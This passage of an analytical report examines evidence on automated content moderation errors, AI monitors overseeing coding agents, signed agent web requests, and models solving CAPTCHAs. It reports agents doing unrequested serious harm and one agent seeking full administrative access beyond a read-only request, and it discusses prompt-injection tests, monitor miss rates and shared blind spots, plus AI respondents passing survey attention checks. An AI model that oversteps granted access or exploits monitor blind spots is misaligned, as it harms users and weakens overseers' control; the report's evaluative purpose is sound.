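TikTok presented the figure as a measure of precision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets out what platforms must report, equates precision with "positive predictive value", the share of flagged items that break the rules. By that definition, 2.4 percent of the roughly 105 million removals made by software were wrong. That is about 2.5 million wrongful removals in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day.

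How close 2.5 million is to the true number of mistakes depends on how TikTok confirmed its decisions. In an earlier report, TikTok (2023) called the outcomes of user appeals the relevant measure of how well its automated moderation worked. If the newer figure also rests on appeals, a wrongful removal counts as a mistake only when the user contests it and wins, so 2.5 million is a minimum. The true number could be much higher, because the 112 million items include comments for the first time (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*) and few people are likely to appeal over a deleted comment. If staff rechecked a random sample instead, the figure would be much more informative.

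Worldwide figures give some reason to suspect a higher error rate. In the last three months of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos, 152.6 million of them automatically, and reinstated 8.36 million (4.8 percent of removals) after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If software was wrong 2.4 percent of the time everywhere, its mistakes account for about 3.7 million of the reinstated videos. The other 4.7 million would have to come from the 22.7 million videos that were not removed automatically, so TikTok would have reversed about a fifth of those removals. This is possible, since staff may well get the hardest cases, but software may also make more mistakes outside the EU.

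Reinstatement rates are a poor measure of how often moderators make mistakes in different countries. TikTok removed 4.69 million videos in Iraq in the same quarter and restored 148,663, or 3.2 percent, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*. TikTok may have made fewer mistakes in Iraq than elsewhere, or Iraqi users may have appealed less often.

Even the less flattering worldwide figure means that TikTok removed and later reinstated only about 1 upload in 4,200. The removed videos were about 0.5 percent of all uploads, which implies some 35 billion uploads. The imaginary service's monitor, by comparison, wrongly flagged 1 harmless action in 100. TikTok's software has an easier task because rule-breaking videos are much more common than that service's harmful actions, and TikTok can reserve automatic removal for the clearest cases.

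A platform that removes only the clearest cases could report near-perfect precision and still miss most of the hate speech on its service. The regulation therefore requires a second figure, *recall*, the share of all rule-breaking material that the software catches.

TikTok has come to rely more on software for moderation. It reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report on the first half of 2026, when software made 94.1 percent of about 104 million removals, according to Social Media Today.

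### Meta's comparison with human reviewers

By June 2026, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company was aiming for at least 90 percent in some categories by the end of the year, according to the *Financial Times*, which Wallace cites. Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average when enforcing its rules, and found 10 percent more real violations.

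Neither percentage means much without the human error rate. If people get 10 in 100 removals wrong, the new systems get 8.7 wrong, but if people get only 1 in 100 wrong, the systems get 0.87 wrong, which is hardly a noticeable difference. If Meta's software removed over 15 percent more posts than people did, the total number of wrongful removals would rise even though each removal was 13 percent less likely to be a mistake.

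Some of Meta's employees describe the change very differently. They told the *Guardian* in November that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often take down posts that they should leave alone (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Users then find it harder to get a mistake fixed, because some of the teams that used to help have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and others no longer exist.

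These employees may fear for their jobs, and a few anonymous accounts can't establish an error rate. But both they and Meta's average could be right. Suppose that 80 percent of decisions concern posts in English and that people get 10 percent wrong in every language. If the software gets 7 percent wrong in English and 15.5 percent wrong in other languages, its average error rate is 8.7 percent, 13 percent lower than people's. Users who post in other languages would face 55 percent more mistakes than they did with human reviewers.

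In a case against Meta in Brazil, President Lula's campaign said that Meta's automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about Lula's opponent Flávio Bolsonaro. A monitor that made the same one-word error would mistake an insult for support. Meta could answer much of the employees' criticism by publishing its test results for each language, along with the human error rates.

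### When outsiders review the decisions

People in the EU can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. Its staff look at the disputed post and decide whether the platform applied its own rules correctly, but the platform does not have to comply with the decision.

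From April 2025 to March 2026, staff at Appeals Centre Europe saw the content in 2,907 of the cases they decided, and they disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of those (59 percent). The centre's *Transparency Report* breaks the figure down by type of dispute.

| What the platform had done | Cases in which the centre saw the content | Share in which it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Left a reported post up | more than 2,100 | 63 percent |
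| Removed a post | nearly 600 | 52 percent |
| Suspended an account | fewer than 150 | 35 percent |

The reviewed cases are not representative of all platform decisions, so the centre's rate of disagreement does not show that platforms get most decisions wrong. People bring a dispute when they think they have a good case, and most correct decisions never reach the centre. Campaign groups also submit posts in bulk. Three groups that work against hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 68 percent of those. Almost half of all reviewed cases concerned hate speech that a platform had left up. Without that category, the overall rate of disagreement falls from 59 to 48 percent.

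The same reasoning applies to appeals that platforms handle themselves. Users appealed 165 million decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission. That reversal rate is compatible with a precision of 97.6 percent, because if users contested 1 removal in 20 and won 30 percent of the time, platforms would reverse only 1.5 percent of all removals.

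Missing evidence is a bigger problem for the centre's figures. In another 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the content, sometimes saying it couldn't find it, so the centre decided for the user by default. The platforms' error rate across all the centre's decisions could therefore be anywhere from 17 percent, if they were right in all of those cases, to 88 percent, if they were wrong in all of them. Suspended accounts are the worst affected, with Meta supplying the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram suspensions.

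The figures also don't test the systems that Meta's employees complained about. They don't separate automated decisions from human ones, and nearly all of the period came before Meta announced its new tools in March 2026. They are most useful as evidence of misses. When the centre reviewed posts that TikTok had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, it disagreed with TikTok in 242 of 291 cases. A figure for the precision of TikTok's removals would not have shown this. The results also give some support to the complaint about smaller languages. The Slovak group digiQ mostly sent in posts in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that nobody had assessed, and the centre found that 84 percent of those it reviewed broke the rules.

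### Monitors of agents

Public evidence on monitors of agents comes mainly from the companies that build them. To assess its monitor for Claude Code in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The threshold for serious harm was damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review.

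This comparison has the advantage of covering people's own projects, where a bad approval has real consequences. But users chose which mode to work in, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. For example, each mode could have had 10,000 sessions, five of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems caught all the harmful sessions and flagged 80 manual sessions and 208 automatic ones in total, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, although both modes were equally safe. Anthropic would need to publish the total number of sessions to rule this out.

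Outside testers have also looked for the monitor's weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week trial. Anthropic strengthened the monitor, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across the seen and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Repairing a monitor can therefore make it miss attacks it used to catch, and an operator that retests only the old failures won't find these new misses.

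Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7 percent figure does not estimate how much the monitor misses in ordinary use. Ordinary mistakes might be easier to catch because nobody is trying to hide them, or harder because a mistaken command can look exactly like a sensible one.

A second outside test provides little evidence about how well Anthropic's monitor works, because Anthropic's models resisted almost every attack without it. Anthropic hired a company called Trajectory Labs to test *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. The testers tried 72 scenarios ten times each. With the monitors off, the average success rate was 0.09 percent against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the monitors on, no attempt succeeded against any of three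 Claude models, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's monitor. OpenAI's monitor thus stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is better evidence that a monitor can help than Anthropic's perfect score. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

The payroll company Gusto reports that the monitor has blocked at least one action in about 10 percent of its sessions. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the monitor is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure can't show this because it counts harmful actions and false alarms together.

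### Whether a monitor shares the agent's blind spots

Most of these tests used harmful actions that testers had written. In ordinary use, an agent often does harm because it has wrongly judged an action to be safe. If the monitor is a similar model with similar training, it may make the same mistake. A monitor that catches 89 percent of planted commands, as Anthropic's did in its experiment with 1,053 testers, could then catch a much smaller share of the agent's own mistakes.

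Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, though mainly on exam questions and similar tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If models picked at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models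 improved.

Neither study tested monitors of agents, and choosing an answer in an exam is different from deciding whether a command exceeds a user's instructions. But they make it unsafe to assume that a second model adds an independent check. If two monitors each miss a share *m* of harmful actions, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

of them. With *m* at 11 percent, roughly the miss rate on the planted commands, two independent monitors would together miss only 1.2 percent. At a correlation of 0.5 they would miss 6.1 percent, and if their misses coincided completely the second monitor would add nothing.

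Some evidence is more favorable to automated monitors. At Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The monitor, by default another Claude model, detected that the role went far beyond the request. This fits the argument of Trębacz and colleagues that a separate reviewer has no task of its own to finish. However, Anthropic chose this example from the monitor's successes, which would not include mistakes that both models missed.

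Shared blind spots could also distort the comparison of 6.3 and 2.4 percent, because a model did the grading. If the grader tends to overlook the same harm as the monitor, it will undercount the harm that automatic review missed. It may count a larger share of the harm that people let through, since the monitor had not already removed the kinds that models recognise. Adding human graders would help only partly, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught very few of the commands that the monitor missed.

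### What an independent test would need

To measure errors in content moderation, outsiders would need a random sample of posts from each language, including posts that nobody had appealed. Several trained speakers of the language would judge each post without knowing what the platform had done. A thousand automatic removals per language would be enough to tell an error rate of 2.4 percent from one of 4.8 percent. For all 24 official EU languages, with three people each spending 72 seconds on every post, the judging would take about 180 eight-hour shifts. That is very little work for a company that removes more than 100 million items in six months.

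Measuring misses would take more effort. If 1 in 1,000 of the posts still online broke the rules, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one violation. Researchers would have to sample more heavily from posts that users had reported or that the software had scored as borderline, then correct their estimates for the uneven sampling.

Testing Meta's claim also requires human reviewers and the new systems to judge the same posts, and the panel to decide who was right. If people are wrong 10 percent of the time and software 8.7 percent, detecting the difference reliably would take about 8,000 posts, and detecting it in each language would take more.

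The main obstacle to this test is access to data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The test would also need posts that the platforms had already taken down.

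A fair test of agent monitors would randomly assign sessions to manual approval or automatic review and count serious harm in all of them, flagged or not. If such harm occurred in 10 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 4 of every 10,000 automatic ones, each group would need about 30,000 sessions to detect the difference. People couldn't read that many, so models from several developers would have to screen them. People would then check every session that any model marked as suspicious and a random sample of the rest.

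To measure shared blind spots, researchers would collect real harmful actions by agents that were discovered through users' complaints or damaged systems, not through a monitor's flags. They would then run monitors from several developers on the same records. If a monitor missed more of the mistakes made by its own developer's agents than equally capable monitors did, operators should buy the agent and the monitor from different companies. If all the monitors missed mostly the same actions, changing suppliers would help little, and operators would have to prevent those actions with enforced limits.

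## Does proof of who sent something show that it can be trusted?

Finding out who sent a request is easier than judging whether the request is harmful, as an automated monitor must, so several large companies have begun signing the web requests their agents make. This helps sites decide which agents to let in only to the extent that a sender's identity indicates how it will behave. Email, telephone networks and encrypted websites have authenticated senders for years, so their results offer some guidance.

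### How an agent signs a request

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by their network address and the name they send, but any program can send another program's name. Cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers and reassign them, so a list of trusted addresses soon goes out of date.

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, adds a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works. Their text became a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which agrees the internet's technical standards, on 1 September 2026. It may still change, and Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* already lists a revision from 29 October. In the September version, the process has four steps:

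1. The operator publishes its public key in a file on a web domain it controls.
2. When the agent requests a page, it lists the site it is contacting, the time, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key and the web address that leads to the key file. It signs the list and attaches it to the request.
3. The site fetches the key file from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and picks the key that matches the fingerprint.
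4. The site checks the signature and makes sure it has not expired.

If the site can't fetch the file, it can't check whether the signature is valid. Meunier and Major recommend treating such a request as "unverified" rather than "invalid", and using other evidence to decide what to do with it.

A minimal signature covers the site's name but not the page or anything the agent types into a form. To cover a form's contents, the agent has to add a hash of them. So a minimal signature on the Philadelphia tip would have linked Anthropic to a request to the site, but not to the words of the tip.

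Someone who gets a copy of a minimal signature can also reuse it on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused signatures. In October 2025, Cloudflare engineer Christopher Patton warned that the method might not be secure enough for this purpose. He and a colleague proposed tying each signature to one encrypted connection (Patton, 2025), but the September draft doesn't require that.

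Stolen keys are harder to deal with because the protocol has no way to cancel one immediately. The operator can remove the key from its file, but each site keeps accepting the key until its saved copy of the file expires. In the draft's sample file, that can take a day.

### What a valid signature leaves open

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at a particular address signed the listed parts of the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. (Nor does it show that a person is behind the account the agent is using.)

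Google's signed requests point to a domain ending in ".goog", and a site has to learn from another source that Google owns that domain. A fraudster can also register a domain and publish a key there, and the resulting signatures will be just as valid. If a customer asks an agent to compare phone contracts but the agent cancels one instead, the site can't detect the mistake from the signature.

An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start again under a new one. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. A site that recognises a returning agent can still count complaints against it, limit its requests or ban it.

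*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) measured how sites treat agents and found another reason for agents to sign their requests. Sites most often turn agents away, and a few intermediaries do this on behalf of many sites. Big companies can identify themselves by owning blocks of network addresses, but many other operators cannot afford them. The paper therefore favours signed requests, which would let any operator prove its identity. This would remove a real disadvantage for small operators, although an intermediary could still refuse an operator it had never heard of.

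For this reason, companies that check signatures add rules of their own. Cloudflare, for example, recognises "signed agents", which mostly act for individual users. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, these agents must sign their requests and comply with the company's policy. The signature lets Cloudflare apply its decisions to the right agent, but any assurance about the agent's conduct comes from the policy and Cloudflare's willingness to enforce it. Reyzelman (2026) makes a similar point in *Intent, Not Identity*, writing that the web's new identity systems will show who is making a request but not whether to allow it.

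### How many agents sign

Until recently, almost no AI agents signed their requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documented 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did. Six identified themselves much as an ordinary Chrome browser does, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI.

More companies now sign their agents' requests or check such signatures. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs its browser traffic, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai verify signatures for the sites they serve. Google signs only some requests from some of its agents, and its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* tells site owners to keep using the older checks as well. Meta began signing some requests from Muse, its personal agent, around 12 October 2026, without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo,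 2026) reports that the security company DataDome noticed the change but still saw few signed requests from Meta at the end of the month.

Most legitimate agent traffic appears to carry no verified identity. Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, found none in 97.7 percent of the legitimate agent sessions it observed from July to September 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). Arkose sees only its own customers' sites, but Lumar also describes Web Bot Auth as "still niche on the open web".

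The share of agent requests that are signed could rise quickly, because a few companies send most of the traffic. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* that two companies' agents made most of the agent requests HUMAN Security saw in one month, and that Muse alone now makes most of those the firm sees. If Meta signed everything Muse sends, the signed share would rise more than if hundreds of small operators did the same.

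Muse also uses pages where identity matters. DataDome counted 29.1 million requests from Muse in its first 12 days of full availability. In a sample, 8.9 percent of requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms, and 81 percent of those went to forms (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). If the sample was typical, Muse made about 175,000 requests a day to pages with forms.

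### A false agent and a hidden one

A case from the security vendor Cequence shows one kind of deception that signing can expose. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. Attackers were testing stolen usernames and passwords, according to *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026). They made about 1.5 times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across five industries that week.

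In the other case, a real agent looked like a person. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, new automated visits began reaching a telephone company's sites. Within three weeks they grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts while identifying itself as an ordinary desktop browser. Cequence recognised it when a new browser version came out. Human customers took about two weeks to update, while the share of this traffic on the new version rose from almost none to around 98 percent in 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all its browsers together. Cequence judged more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions to be automated but not malicious, and the telephone company let them continue under monitoring.

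If the real agent signed all its requests, the marketplace could detect and refuse the attackers' requests, because they would use the agent's name without its signature. Signing would not expose the agent that looked like a browser, because it claimed no name that a site could check. Meunier and Major stress that a site can learn nothing about a sender from a missing signature, since most requests from people are also unsigned.

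Impostors are hard to detect while operators sign only part of their traffic. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 genuine requests a day from a well-known agent and 1,000 false ones in its name. If the operator signs 20 percent of its requests, rejecting all unsigned requests blocks the 1,000 false ones but also 8,000 genuine ones. If the operator signs 99 percent, the same rule blocks only 100 genuine requests. Google's advice to keep the older checks is sensible for now, but sites that follow it can't yet treat a missing signature as proof of an impostor.

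Similar cases have occurred outside the marketplace. Cequence Security's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one attacker who posed as 32 different AI bots while looking for passwords and other credentials. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports more than 6 million requests from senders posing as AI crawlers to search for private files. Universal signing would stop attackers from using well-known names in this way, but they could still return without a name, so a site would need another way to recognise them.

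Cequence recommends judging visitors by what they do. A visitor that goes only to the sign-in page and fails every time is attacking the site, whatever name it uses. At one consumer brand, this approach blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, about 82 percent of which had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. Cequence sells such analysis, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but a site can recognise 414,210 failed visits as abuse without a signature.

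Behaviour is a less helpful guide to trust when an agent is buying something. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* points out that an agent that browses quickly and makes a purchase could be a customer's shopping assistant or a fraud operation, and the two may behave identically. In Cequence's sample of 281,627 agent visits, about one in seven went beyond reading and comparing to booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. For these visits, a shop would benefit from knowing which company's agent was visiting and whether that company's earlier purchases had led to complaints.

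### Email after Google's 2024 rules

Email is the closest thing to a large trial of this idea. Originally, people could easily send a message under someone else's address, so engineers added three checks. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature that receivers check against a key the owner publishes. DMARC ties these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

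For years many senders didn't authenticate their email. In February 2024 Google began to require three authentication standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google later reported a 65 percent drop in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. The rule changed what senders did because those who ignored it risked losing access to Gmail's users.

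Fraud changed much less. In *business email compromise*, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. The FBI received 21,489 complaints about it in 2023 and 21,442 in 2024, while reported losses fell from about $2.9 billion to $2.8 billion. Google aimed its rules at bulk mail, so they were unlikely to stop a fraudster who sends a few carefully chosen messages. The figures also cover all email providers and include only reported cases.

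Many phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, also pass the checks. The security company Darktrace reported that 70 percent of the 30.4 million phishing emails it detected over roughly the course of 2024 passed DMARC. The check can work correctly and still pass a fraudulent message, because the message can come from exactly the domain it names. Darktrace counts the messages that reached its customers after other filters had removed some, so the share among all phishing mail may be lower.

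Google's rules also require bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3 percent, which means fewer than 15 complaints a day for a sender of 5,000 daily messages. Authentication makes this limit enforceable, because Google can count complaints against a domain without blaming its owner for forged mail. Sites could hold signed agents to a similar limit, and this seems a better reason for signing than the hope that attackers will be unable to sign.

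### Telephone calls with a signature

American telephone companies had to do something similar under a 2019 law against robocalls, which are automated calls with a recorded message. Under the system, called STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's telephone company signs each call and grades how much it knows about the caller. An A means the company knows the customer and has established their right to use the number shown. A B means it knows the customer but has not established that right, and a C means it only passed the call on from elsewhere. Large companies had to start signing by the end of June 2021.

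YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimates that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, 45.9 billion in 2020, 50.5 billion in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. The count was higher in 2024 than in 2021, when the deadline for signing calls took effect. The pandemic probably reduced the 2020 figure, and YouMail includes calls people want, such as appointment reminders. The Federal Trade Commission, however, reported in late 2024 that complaints about unwanted calls had fallen by more than half since 2021. Signing may have contributed to the drop, but so may call-blocking apps and lawsuits against the companies that carried the worst traffic.

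Many call signatures also never arrive, because older parts of the telephone network can't carry them. TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls, found that at the end of 2024 only about two-fifths of calls still had a signature when they reached the receiving phone company. It has also found signed robocalls, some with an A, the highest rating.

A signature helps identify robocalls only if robocalls and other calls are signed at different rates. If 40 percent of each are signed, a signed call is as likely to be a robocall as an unsigned one. If 10 percent of robocalls and 60 percent of other calls are signed, a signature is good evidence that a call is not a robocall. That evidence weakens as robocallers find companies willing to sign their calls, even though the cryptography remains sound.

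In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a local Democratic politician, who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls on the network, had signed them with an A, the rating that means the caller has the right to use the number displayed. The signatures were valid, but the rating was false because Lingo had not properly checked whether its customer had that right.

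The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, held Lingo responsible for its grades, and the company agreed to pay $1 million. This supports the view that institutions should answer for outcomes. The signature didn't protect any voter on the day, but Lingo had signed a specific claim that the regulator could show was wrong. A Web Bot Auth signature contains no comparable claim about the agent's customer, so a regulator would have less basis for holding the signer responsible.

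### The padlock that phishing sites also had

Website encryption spread much further than signed calls. A site obtains a *certificate*, a signed statement that a certain key belongs to its domain, and the browser uses it to set up a private connection. Public logs of certificates help outsiders find any issued wrongly. Browsers used to mark such connections with a padlock. Google reports that 30 to 45 percent of page loads in Chrome were encrypted in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent by about 2020. People on the same network can no longer easily read or alter what passes between most sites and their visitors.

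Phishing sites adopted encryption too. About 10 percent used it in early 2017 and 84 percent at the end of 2020, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. Certificates had to become free and easy to obtain for honest sites to adopt them, and this helped dishonest sites just as much.

The padlock in a browser's address bar showed that the connection was private, but many people took it to mean that the site was safe. In a 2021 study by Google, only 11 percent of participants understood what the padlock meant. Google replaced it in Chrome in 2023 with a neutral settings icon, partly because nearly all phishing sites displayed the padlock by then.

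Web Bot Auth could run into the same problem if it succeeds. As long as only careful operators sign their requests, a signature suggests that an operator is careful, and sites may get good results by favouring signed requests. Once signing is routine and operators who don't sign lose access, fraudsters will have the same reason to sign as everyone else. A study of today's small group of signers could therefore overestimate how useful signatures will be later.

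### Signed permission to buy something

To accept a payment from an agent, a shop needs to know both who the agent is and what the customer allowed. Meunier and Major leave authorisation and delegation out of their protocol, and other companies have started to build on top of it or alongside it.

AP2, the payment standard from Google, PayPal and others, turns the customer's permission into a signed record called a *mandate*. Suppose a customer wants running shoes for under $120. If the customer is present for the purchase, the process works like this:

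1. The agent finds a pair, and the shop signs a description of the cart, including the item and the price.
2. The customer looks at the cart and signs it too.
3. A separate record tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and that the customer was present.

If the customer will be away, they sign their conditions in advance, such as the type of shoe, the maximum price and a deadline. The agent can then complete the purchase when it finds something that fits. (A spending cap that the payment system enforces is a different tool, because it limits the agent whether or not anyone checks the records.)

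Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, is closer to Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard built their schemes on the same foundation, and Mastercard's was later used for the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands. Under Visa's protocol, the agent signs its request for a specific page of a shop's site, and a label shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also attach payment details and information that helps the shop recognise the customer. Visa keeps a register of the agents it has approved. Because the agent signs the request, not the customer, the shop relies on the agent's account of what the customer wants and on Visa's judgement in approving the agent.

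These records could make disputes easier to settle. If the customer signed a limit of $120 and the agent paid $150, the record shows that the agent overspent. If the shop signed a cart with one pair of shoes and sent another, the shop is at fault. Without a record, a bank might have only the customer's word against the shop's.

The hard cases are purchases where every signature is valid but the customer is still unhappy. A shopper who asks for "comfortable shoes for long runs" may get shoes that cost under $120 and arrive on time but hurt their feet. An agent can also fill a cart based on a misleading product page, then present it to the customer to sign.

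How much a customer's signature proves depends on how carefully the customer read what they signed. Anthropic's testers refused just 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands, and shoppers who approve many carts may read them no more carefully. A shop or an agent's operator could then use a signed mandate to blame the customer for failures the customer had little control over, making them a "moral crumple zone", unless card rules, contracts or consumer law prevent it.

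### Measuring what signatures change

| System | What a valid check shows | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Someone with a key published at a certain address signed parts of the request | Sites can recognise a returning agent without relying on its network address | In mid-2026, 97.7 percent of legitimate agent sessions in Arkose's data had no verified identity |
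| Email authentication | The domain shown to the reader authorised the message | Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65 percent | Complaints about business email compromise went from 21,489 to 21,442 |
| Caller authentication | A telephone company vouched for the caller to a stated degree | Regulators can hold the signing company to its claim | Robocalls rose from 50.5 billion in 2021 to 52.8 billion in 2024 |
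| Web encryption | The connection to the named domain is private | Encrypted page loads in Chrome rose from 30–45 percent to 95–99 percent | The encrypted share of phishing sites rose from 10 to 84 percent |
| Signed payment permissions | The customer (AP2) or the agent (Visa) signed certain terms | Banks and shops have a record to use in disputes | The record can't show that the purchase was what the customer wanted |

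Comparing signed and unsigned agents won't settle whether signing reduces harm, because careful operators probably adopt signing first and would behave better anyway. A fairer test would use a large group of similar sites and a few agents whose operators sign every request. Researchers would randomly choose half the sites to refuse unsigned requests claiming to come from those agents, while the other half kept their existing checks. They would count stolen accounts, disputed payments and false form submissions across all traffic, including traffic that appears to come from people. If attacks under the agents' names disappeared but the total number of stolen accounts stayed the same, the attackers would have switched to other false identities.

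The trial would have to be large. If 10 in every 10,000 sessions were harmful under the old checks and 5 in 10,000 under the new ones, each group would need about 47,000 sessions to detect the difference. It would need even more because sessions on the same site resemble each other. The trial should also run for a year or longer, since phishing sites took several years to adopt the padlock.

Payment companies could test mandates more easily. They could randomly assign agents' purchases to either a signed mandate or the ordinary process, then count the disputes and record who bore the loss. About 2,300 purchases in each group would be enough to detect a fall in disputes from 2 in 100 purchases to 1 in 100. The companies would also need to ask a sample of customers who didn't complain whether they got what they wanted, because customers who signed for the wrong item may assume that a dispute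 is hopeless.

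## Can a service establish that a person is behind an account?

Recognising a signed agent does not establish whether a person is behind any of a site's other accounts. Online exam providers need to confirm that the right person is at the keyboard. Operators of polls, forums and review sites mostly need each account to belong to a different person, because one person posing as a thousand can drown out everyone else. A check that meets one of these needs may not meet the other.

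### Puzzles that machines now solve

A *CAPTCHA* is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the photographs that contain traffic lights. In 2024, a team at ETH Zurich built a program that solved every image puzzle it encountered in Google's reCAPTCHAv2. The program needed no more attempts than a person does, as Porcelli (2026) notes in *Clear Human Web*, a proposal for sites that admit only visitors a person vouches for.

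That program did nothing else, but by 2026 general-purpose models could solve many of these puzzles too. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90 percent on average, and the others solved between 9 and 74 percent. Five of the eight read at least 97 percent of the distorted text correctly. On the hardest type, which required selecting a set of icons in the right order, the best model still succeeded 55.5 percent of the time. Scores fell on cluttered pages, and fell further when the test also judged how the model moved and clicked. Developers have released stronger models since June, so the top scores are probably out of date.

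Even the middling scores are a problem for a site, because a program can try again. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) calls a pass rate of 50 percent a critical failure. If attempts are independent, a program with that rate has an 87.5 percent chance of passing within three tries. A site can limit the number of tries, but people fail these puzzles too, so a strict limit could also lock some of them out.

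Even a CAPTCHA that no machine could solve would show only that a person solved it, and that person may not be the account's owner. According to Porcelli, by 2010 people were solving CAPTCHAs for others at prices as low as a dollar per thousand.

Online surveys rely on a milder test called an attention check, a question that catches respondents who aren't reading. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood reported building an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of these checks. He calculated that the 2024 US presidential race was close enough that adding between 10 and 52 of its answers, at about five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the election. Nobody knows how many survey answers already come from AI respondents.

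### Recognising agents by their traces

A service can examine a visitor's technical traces, such as its browser details and how it moves around a page, instead of setting a puzzle. Three teams tested this in 2026 on websites they had built for the purpose, and all three told agents from people almost perfectly under their own test conditions.

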